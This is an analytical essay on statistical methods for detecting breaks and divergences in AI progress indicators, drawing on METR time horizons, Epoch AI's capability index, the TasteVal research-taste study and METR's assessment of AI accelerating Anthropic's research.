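In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. The formula from Ho and colleagues predicts a horizon of 181 minutes for GPT-5, so the model went from 0.4 doublings below the prediction to 0.2 above it. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. Splicing the new figures onto the old ones would have shown a burst of progress that was due to the change in tasks.

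Epoch AI re-estimates every ECI score except those of its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whenever models or benchmarks join the index. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in the edition with data to December 2025, but trailed it by a quarter of a point in the September 2026 edition. Between the two editions, the scores of the earlier edition's ten highest-scoring models, excluding GPT-5, changed by a root mean square of about 0.8 points. By comparison, record scores scatter around their trend by only 1.2 points.

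If the revisions are independent of that scatter, allowing for them widens the control limits by about 20%. The wider limits cover ordinary refits but not a change of method. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the index switched to each model's best result across all settings, which can help only models tested in several settings.

Anthropic's own version of the index shows how much the choice of benchmarks can change a prediction. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found an R² above 0.99 between that index and METR's horizons, and used the fit to predict a horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic then calculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* gives a new prediction of 33.8 hours, a drop of a quarter of a doubling, although nobody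 had retested Mythos Preview. A close fit to one set of scores therefore does not ensure that predictions will stay the same when the index is recalculated.

Different versions of a model can share a name, which can also lead to mismatched data. Anthropic first scaled its index by assigning a score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version. Epoch AI scores the October version about four points higher, a difference that corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. METR's result for Mythos Preview came from an early version of the model, while Anthropic's score was for the version it launched.

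The environmental group Globaia charts the ECI with GPT-4 at 122 and a model from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, at 174. The September trend line would be near 168 by then, so the new record would be a jump of five standard deviations if both sets of numbers used the same scale. They may not, because the September table has GPT-4 at 126. The mismatch could also arise because Globaia's figure is for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch AI scores at 121.9. The whole trend line needs to be recalculated from the November edition before the jump can be called a divergence.

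The general remedy is to keep a dated copy of every edition and never subtract a number in one edition from a number in another. But recalculating everything may leave each new edition with a shorter history. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some older ones were no longer available. Recalculating can also add or remove past alarms, and the average run lengths in the standard tables do not account for that.

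### Ceilings

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has few tasks that long and none over 30 hours. On the seven-model line, 16 hours corresponds to an ECI of about 157, and every ECI record since GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 has been higher. The relation between the two indicators therefore hasn't been reliably measurable for the best models since the spring.

Entering 16 hours for every model at the ceiling would create a false divergence. Claude Fable 5 has a predicted horizon of 40 hours, so a recorded value of 16 would be 1.3 doublings below the prediction, enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

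Measurements beyond the ceiling are no more reliable. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. The line predicts 31 hours, so the lowest figure is 1.5 doublings below the prediction, the middle one 1.2 above, and the highest more than three above. All three would raise an alarm, but the scoring rule determines whether the alarm indicates that AI agents have fallen behind their benchmark scores or moved ahead of them.

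An accurate chart would record the value as "at least 16 hours" and use a method for censored data, which uses only the probability of a value above 16. Such a chart can still detect horizons falling behind the ECI, but not horizons pulling ahead of it, as they would if agents' abilities suddenly accelerated. The 80% horizon is still well below 16 hours, since METR estimated it at 3 hours and 6 minutes for the early Mythos Preview. But it depends more on the shape of the fitted curve, and METR's alternative fits up to double it. The lasting solution is to add longer tasks, which are slow and expensive to build because somebody has to spend days completing each one to measure how long it takes.

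### A reworded question

Adoption series come from surveys, and in November 2025 the US Census Bureau reworded its question to businesses about AI use. Suppose a hypothetical new wording raised the measured share of users from 10% to 15%, when the share had been rising by one point a quarter. The series would show five quarters' growth in one reading, and every joint chart that includes it would raise an alarm.

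The analyst can add a step when the question wording changes, so that the model estimates separate levels before and after. But the model then can't distinguish the step from a real change in adoption in the same quarter. After four independent readings, the new level is still uncertain by half a standard deviation, which is enough to make a CUSUM unreliable. If the new wording covers uses of AI that grow at a different rate, the model must also estimate a second slope. Asking some businesses both questions would measure the step directly, but only the Census Bureau can do that, and only during the changeover.

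### Missing compute figures

Epoch AI's tables often lack training compute figures for recent closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. If an analyst drops models without a figure, the remaining ones will increasingly be open-weight models, which developers release for anyone to run. In 2026, these have trailed the best closed models by an average of eight ECI points. A panel of compute and capability data that follows closed models up to 2025 and open ones afterwards would show a drop in capability, even though only the panel's membership had changed.

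Filling the gaps carries a different risk, because the estimates can hide a divergence. An estimate taken from the compute trend can't diverge from that trend. An estimate worked back from the model's capability score is worse, because it makes the relation being tested look perfect. The analyst can instead draw many values from a wide range and repeat the test with each. If the true figure could be three times higher or lower than the best guess, the range covers eight months of growth in each direction at the current fivefold annual rate, and only a very large divergence would stand out. Quarterly chip sales have fewer gaps, but they also count chips that run models for customers, so they don't measure training compute alone.

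### Indicators that share inputs

Two indicators can move together because they share input data. Suppose two series have independent real deviations with a variance of one each, and both include an input whose error also has a variance of one. Their correlation will be 0.5, even though the quantities they measure are unrelated. The shared error cancels in the difference between them, so the gap looks steady. If one indicator later replaces that input with another whose error is independent and has the same variance, the variance of the gap doubles. Limits set at three standard deviations of the original gap would then give a false alarm about every 29 readings instead of every 370.

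The overlap between the ECI and the time horizon is less direct. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists three sources of tasks for the horizon, which are RE-Bench, HCAST (a broader set of software tasks) and SWAA (a set of short computer tasks). The ECI includes other coding benchmarks, so a developer that concentrates on coding could raise both indicators at once. Still, coding scores alone don't explain why the two indicators agree. Ho and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified scores predicted horizons worse than guessing the average horizon did, though few models had both a score and a horizon.

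To test for overlap, an analyst can rebuild the ECI without its coding benchmarks and see whether its relation to the horizon still holds. The rebuilt index would be noisier, as Anthropic's switch from 25 evaluations to 11 suggests. For compute, spending and chip performance per dollar, the analyst first needs to check where the figures come from. If a spending estimate is just the compute estimate divided by performance per dollar, the three figures will always agree exactly, whatever happens in the industry, and the residual will never trigger an alarm. The relation is a real test only if the spending figures come from company accounts, which are published late and seldom separate training from other spending.

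## Results of break tests on AI indicators

As of November 2026, there seems to be no published T-squared chart or cointegration test for a panel of AI compute, capability, cost and adoption. The closest published studies test for a change in the pace of one series or in the relation between two measures of capability. They still give some idea of how large a change must be, and how long it must last, to be distinguishable from noise.

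### Searching for a break date

The most careful of these tests concerns research taste, the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 AI models eight machine-learning research problems. Each model designed the experiments, and a fixed coding agent ran them on a single chip, with up to 40 hours of computing time. Twenty-four human experts attempted the problems under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each problem was the baseline.

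These runs give two measures. The compute multiplier compares computing time, so a model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier compares final scores, regardless of time, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.30 and a performance multiplier of 1.14.

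To look for a change of pace, Jaffe and Sherburn fit straight lines to the logarithms of these multipliers. A Chow test compares one line through all the data with two separate lines, one before a given date and one after:

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/2] / [RSS₂/(n − 4)]

RSS₁ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, RSS₂ is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of models. The second line adds two coefficients, a slope and an intercept, so the numerator is divided by 2. For the compute multiplier, the single line leaves 18% of the variance unexplained and the two lines leave 4%. With 17 models, F is (0.14/2)/(0.04/13), or about 23. The unrounded figures give 26.5.

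A Chow scan repeats the test at every possible break date and keeps the largest F, called sup-F. Jaffe and Sherburn try every release date that leaves at least three models on each side, which gives 12 candidates. The largest of 12 values will often be high by chance, so the ordinary tables for F do not apply. They find the right p-value with a bootstrap:

1. Fit a single line to the real data and keep the residuals.
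2. Draw residuals at random and add them to the line, which gives an artificial series with no break.
3. Run the whole scan on the artificial series and record its largest F.
4. Do this 3,000 times, and count how often the artificial value is at least as large as the real one.

The next table shows the results. The third column is what the ordinary F distribution would give for a single date chosen in advance.

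| Series | Largest F | p-value for a date chosen in advance | p-value from the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier against date | 26.5 | 0.00003 | Below 0.001 |
| Compute multiplier against the ECI | 14.5 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Performance multiplier against date | 7.2 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

All three scans peak at GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025. For the performance multiplier (last row), an ordinary Chow test at that date gives a p-value of 0.008, but that p-value ignores the fact that the date was chosen by looking at the data. The evidence for a break is weak once the bootstrap accounts for the search over dates.

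The break in the compute multiplier is much stronger. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before GPT-5.2 and every 3.0 months afterwards. The 95% intervals, 6.6 to 54 months and 1.7 to 5.0 months, do not overlap.

Only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2, and they span two and a half years. To check how much the estimated break depends on individual tasks and runs, Jaffe and Sherburn resample both and repeat the scan. The break falls on GPT-5.2 in 48% of these draws and on GPT-5.4, released about three months later, in another 20%. In most of the rest, it falls on Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.7. So the data support a change of pace sometime between late 2025 and spring 2026, but not a precise date. Fixing the date at GPT-5.2 would narrow the interval for the new doubling time to between 2.3 and 4.8 months, but only by ignoring part of the uncertainty.

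The scores for individual models are also imprecise. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differ so much between tasks. But all the models attempted nearly the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set shifts their scores together and affects the trend less.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare old models with GPT-4, later ones with the human experts, and the newest with Opus 5, and then convert all the results to one scale. These changes of baseline could have created a false break, but they fall around the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026, well away from the break. When every model is compared directly with the experts instead, at least 91% of the draws still show a break.

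The bootstrap draws residuals independently, so its p-values are too small if successive models tend to err in the same direction. Krakauer's reordering test on benchmark correlations has the same weakness. The scan also compares a sharp break only with a single straight line. A pace that rose gradually through 2025 and 2026 would produce a large F too, because two straight lines fit a curve better than one does.

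### Why the scan against the ECI tests for divergence

A break against the calendar date can occur without a divergence. If all AI capabilities, including research taste, had sped up together in December 2025, the relation between taste and other indicators could have stayed the same. Using each model's ECI score instead of the date removes this possibility, because the points stay on one line as long as taste and general capability keep their old relation, however fast the models improve.

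The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI before GPT-5.2 and with every 4.6 points afterwards (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8), so the two indicators did not follow a single line across both periods.

The ECI shared part of the acceleration in taste. Taste initially doubled every 14.0 months and every 15.7 ECI points, which implies that the ECI was rising by about 13.5 points a year. The later figures imply about 18.4 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast. Taste sped up by a factor of 4.7 (14.0/3.0), which is roughly the product of 1.4 from the ECI's faster growth and 3.4 from the changed relation between taste and the ECI.

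Like a T-squared alarm, the scan against the ECI could not by itself show which of the two indicators had changed. If the benchmarks behind the ECI had become worse at separating strong models, its scores would have bunched together and taste would have seemed to pull ahead. This is unlikely to explain the whole break, because the scan against the date finds a change in taste without using the ECI.

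This is probably the closest thing to a divergence test on AI indicators so far, but it is not a cointegration test because it doesn't check whether gaps between taste and the ECI used to close. Six early models would be too few to tell. If the two series had unit roots and no link, the bootstrap p-value would be too small.

### How late the alarm comes

Jaffe and Sherburn published their result in October 2026, ten months after the break. Their published multipliers allow a rough reconstruction of whether a scan could have found the break sooner. The reconstruction uses only the models available at each date and multiplies the ordinary p-value by the number of candidate dates.

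| Data up to | Models | Largest F | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of April 2026 | 11 | 8 | 0.10 |
| Late July 2026 | 14 | 12 | 0.02 |

Even though the pace had risen almost fivefold, the scan would not have flagged the change at the 5% level until early summer, six or seven months after it happened. That assumes somebody had already built the benchmark, paid the experts and tested each model on release. An analyst who repeated the scan after every release would also need a stricter limit, which would delay the alarm further.

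Ho and colleagues needed only two to three months to detect a mere doubling in their simulations, which seems very short by comparison. They simulate model capabilities that rise along a straight line until it suddenly steepens, and new benchmarks that get harder at a constant rate. They use these to generate benchmark scores, estimate each model's capability from the scores, and fit a line with one bend to the capabilities of the leading models. The method signals an acceleration when the slope after the bend is more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

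Noise affects the delay most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, which surprised Ho and colleagues. Perhaps most of the delay comes from waiting for enough new models to estimate a slope. An analyst who wants earlier alarms should reduce noise by testing each model on more benchmarks, since nobody outside the companies can influence how many models accelerate.

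The rule's short delay comes with frequent false alarms. When nothing had changed, it raised an alarm in 38% of the simulations on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. It compares two slopes without accounting for their uncertainty, and a slope fitted to a few months of scores varies a lot.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and that the rule would certainly detect such a doubling. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises that probability only to about 40% (0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38)). With the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations, the probability would rise to 64%. Ho and colleagues recommend using their rule to decide what to investigate further, which seems right.

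In real data, Ho and colleagues estimated a 1.95-fold acceleration at the April 2024 break, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their original scale. Their threshold was a factor of 2, so the rule did not flag the best-documented acceleration in the series. A threshold set at the size of the change one wants to detect will miss it about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it.

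The simulation is also generous because it keeps adding harder benchmarks on schedule, whereas a real acceleration could carry models past every available one.

### When one indicator breaks and a related one does not

The compute and performance multipliers come from the same runs, but only the compute multiplier has a significant break (p < 0.001, versus p = 0.12 for the performance multiplier). This difference in significance does not establish that the two diverged. The scan of the performance multiplier also peaks at GPT-5.2, so that multiplier may have a smaller break that cannot be confirmed with only 17 models. A direct test would plot one multiplier against the other and scan that relation for a break, as Jaffe and Sherburn do with the ECI.

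The performance and compute multipliers could also behave differently because progress on a research problem usually slows as the easy improvements run out. Near the expert's final score, a slightly better result therefore corresponds to a large saving in time, so a steady improvement in results can produce an accelerating compute multiplier as models approach the experts. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the performance multiplier rose by 68% and the compute multiplier rose about fourfold. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by only 13%, while the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold.

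The break in the compute multiplier is still real, and it matters to a company that wants to know how much more it can get from its chips. The performance multiplier is the better measure of whether AI research results have suddenly improved, and it has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. If a dashboard includes only one of these multipliers, that choice determines whether it shows an acceleration.

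Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) raises the same problem with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI fits eight curves to each measure, ranging in speed from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

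Epoch AI compares the curves mainly by their average forecast error over the six months after the data used to fit them. It fits each curve to the early data, predicts the later scores, then adds one more observation and repeats the process. This protects against the common mistake of choosing a flexible curve that fits the noise in past data very closely but predicts badly.

For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves gave forecasts that were almost as good, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

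Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 may have diverged from the other three indicators because companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. But it also points out that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If that year contained five evenly spaced scores that scattered around their trend by three points on an ECI-like scale, the early slope would have a standard error of 3.8 points a year. The ECI's acceleration in 2024 was about seven points a year, which is less than two of these standard errors, so an equally large change in WeirdML V2 could easily have gone unnoticed.

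The agreement among the other three measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. The mathematics index draws on FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which Ho and colleagues list among the benchmarks used for the ECI. All three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where companies can train models most easily because a computer can check the answers.

Comparing forecasts doesn't give a false-alarm rate either. Epoch AI checks whether dropping one observation, or a block of them, would change which curve ranks first, and describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal test. The repeated forecasts share most of their data, so if a curve happens to match one stretch of 2025, that match is counted many times.

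The problem is harder with prices. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, but customers care about the cost of completing a task. If the price per token halves while a model uses three times as many tokens on each task, the price per task rises by half. A panel that used token prices could therefore show costs falling when the cost per task was rising.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the price per task by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests, then adjusting for quality with a regression. The pooled index has an annual change of +0.31 from April 2025, with an interval from −0.61 to +1.45. The sign of the change differs across the three versions of the regression, and every interval includes zero.

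Part of the disagreement arises because the estimates use windows of past data of different lengths. A longer window takes longer to fill, so the three series start in different months and describe different periods. The paper specified a 13-month window in advance, which prevented choosing a window to get a particular result. However, that window leaves only a few months of price changes after the base month of March 2026, too few for an informative result.

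The token counts are a more basic problem. For 66% of the observations, *The Price of Intelligence* applies a token count measured later to earlier dates. If a model's token use changed after release, the series would not show the change. With constant token counts, a model's price per task can only move in proportion to its price per token, so the data exclude much of the possible divergence between the two before any test is run. The paper concludes that its data cannot answer the question. Better evidence would require recording token use every month from now on.

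### Placebo dates

A test run only at November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, could easily find the break in AI adoption or public interest that many people would expect, because fitting two separate models to any trending series often improves the fit. A useful check is to run the same test at placebo dates, when nothing special happened. If those results are just as strong, the November 2022 result is weak evidence of a break specific to that date.

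Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, applied this check to the relation between AI patents and public interest, which they measured by Google searches for 20 AI-related terms. They treated each month of 2022 as a possible break. For each month, they compared a single model of the 12 months before and the 12 months after with separate models of the two halves. The score combines how much the separate models improve predictions of patent counts and of searches, so a positive score favours a break.

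Four months contained a milestone: DALL-E 2 in April, Stable Diffusion in August, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October and ChatGPT in November. The other eight were placebos. February, a placebo month, had the highest score, 0.358. DALL-E 2 came second with 0.130, although the text of the paper says that no milestone was in the top three. ChatGPT came 11th out of 12, with −3.71. The average score was nearly the same for milestones (−2.09) and placebos (−2.26).

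Rafe and Das rightly conclude that they found no robust break at a milestone, but their test had little power to detect one. Ten of the 12 scores are negative, which means the separate models usually predicted worse than the single one. Twelve months on each side are probably too few to estimate so many coefficients.

The small number of placebo dates also limits the result, just as a short calibration period limits Andrews and Kim's test. Even if ChatGPT's month had ranked first, that would happen by chance one time in 12 (8%), and one of the four milestones would rank first by chance a third of the time. Neighbouring months also share most of their data.

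Patents are also a poor choice for dating a sudden change. The US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, and Rafe and Das date patents by publication, so most applications published in the year after ChatGPT's launch were filed before it. Public interest could have jumped at once, but half of the score depends on patents, which could barely have reacted by then. A panel that combines chip sales, capability scores and survey results would have similar lags, and a break test at a single common date would miss changes that reach the indicators at different times.

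Placebo dates would be easy to add to other tests. An analyst who claims that capability diverged from compute when a particular model was released could repeat the calculation for every other release date and show where the claimed date ranks among them.

### Weighing several indicators by judgement

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR had several kinds of indicator but no joint statistic to combine them.

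The main estimate of a break is for Anthropic's models. Globaia reports that their scores on the company's own version of the ECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 since, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident that the acceleration was not due to" faster growth in training compute. Capability therefore sped up while compute kept growing at its old rate, so two of the indicators that a joint chart would track diverged.

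Adding other companies' models lowered the ratio substantially, to 1.4. Globaia explains that METR saw two ways to interpret this. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, some of its later gains were catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other companies had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks, their old scores were too high, and 1.4 is too low.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. A simple average of 1.9, 1.4 and 12 would give the polls equal weight and suggest that progress had become five times as fast.

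That judgement has some credibility because METR had criticised survey evidence before it saw the inconvenient answer. In May, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing of the company's survey of model use. METR could not have used T-squared to make this choice, because the test needs a history of how poll answers and benchmark scores vary together, and nobody has one.

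Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is rightly wider than the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8, because the interval doesn't account for doubts about the benchmarks themselves. Infobae notes, for example, that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. If METR chose October 2025 as the dividing line after looking at the scores, the interval is also too narrow, a problem that Jaffe and Sherburn's bootstrap addresses.

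A one-off jump could produce much the same ratio as a lasting change of pace. Suppose Anthropic's scores had kept rising by 15 points a year, except for a single jump of about nine points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would rise by 29 points. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a jump at Claude Mythos with no other change. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and including them did raise the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Globaia cites other commentators who think a one-time jump still fits as well as a self-reinforcing acceleration. A Chow test with separate lines before and after the jump could help distinguish these possibilities, but only with more scores than a few new models provide.

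METR also estimates that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. It is much less certain than the acceleration, because a break test can show that a relation changed, but attributing the change to AI requires ruling out other causes. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

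Readers cannot check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

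Even with the full evidence, an outsider could not calculate how often an assessment like this would report a doubling when nothing had changed. METR could begin to estimate this rate by writing down its weights before the next assessment and applying them to earlier years, when most people agree the pace was steady.
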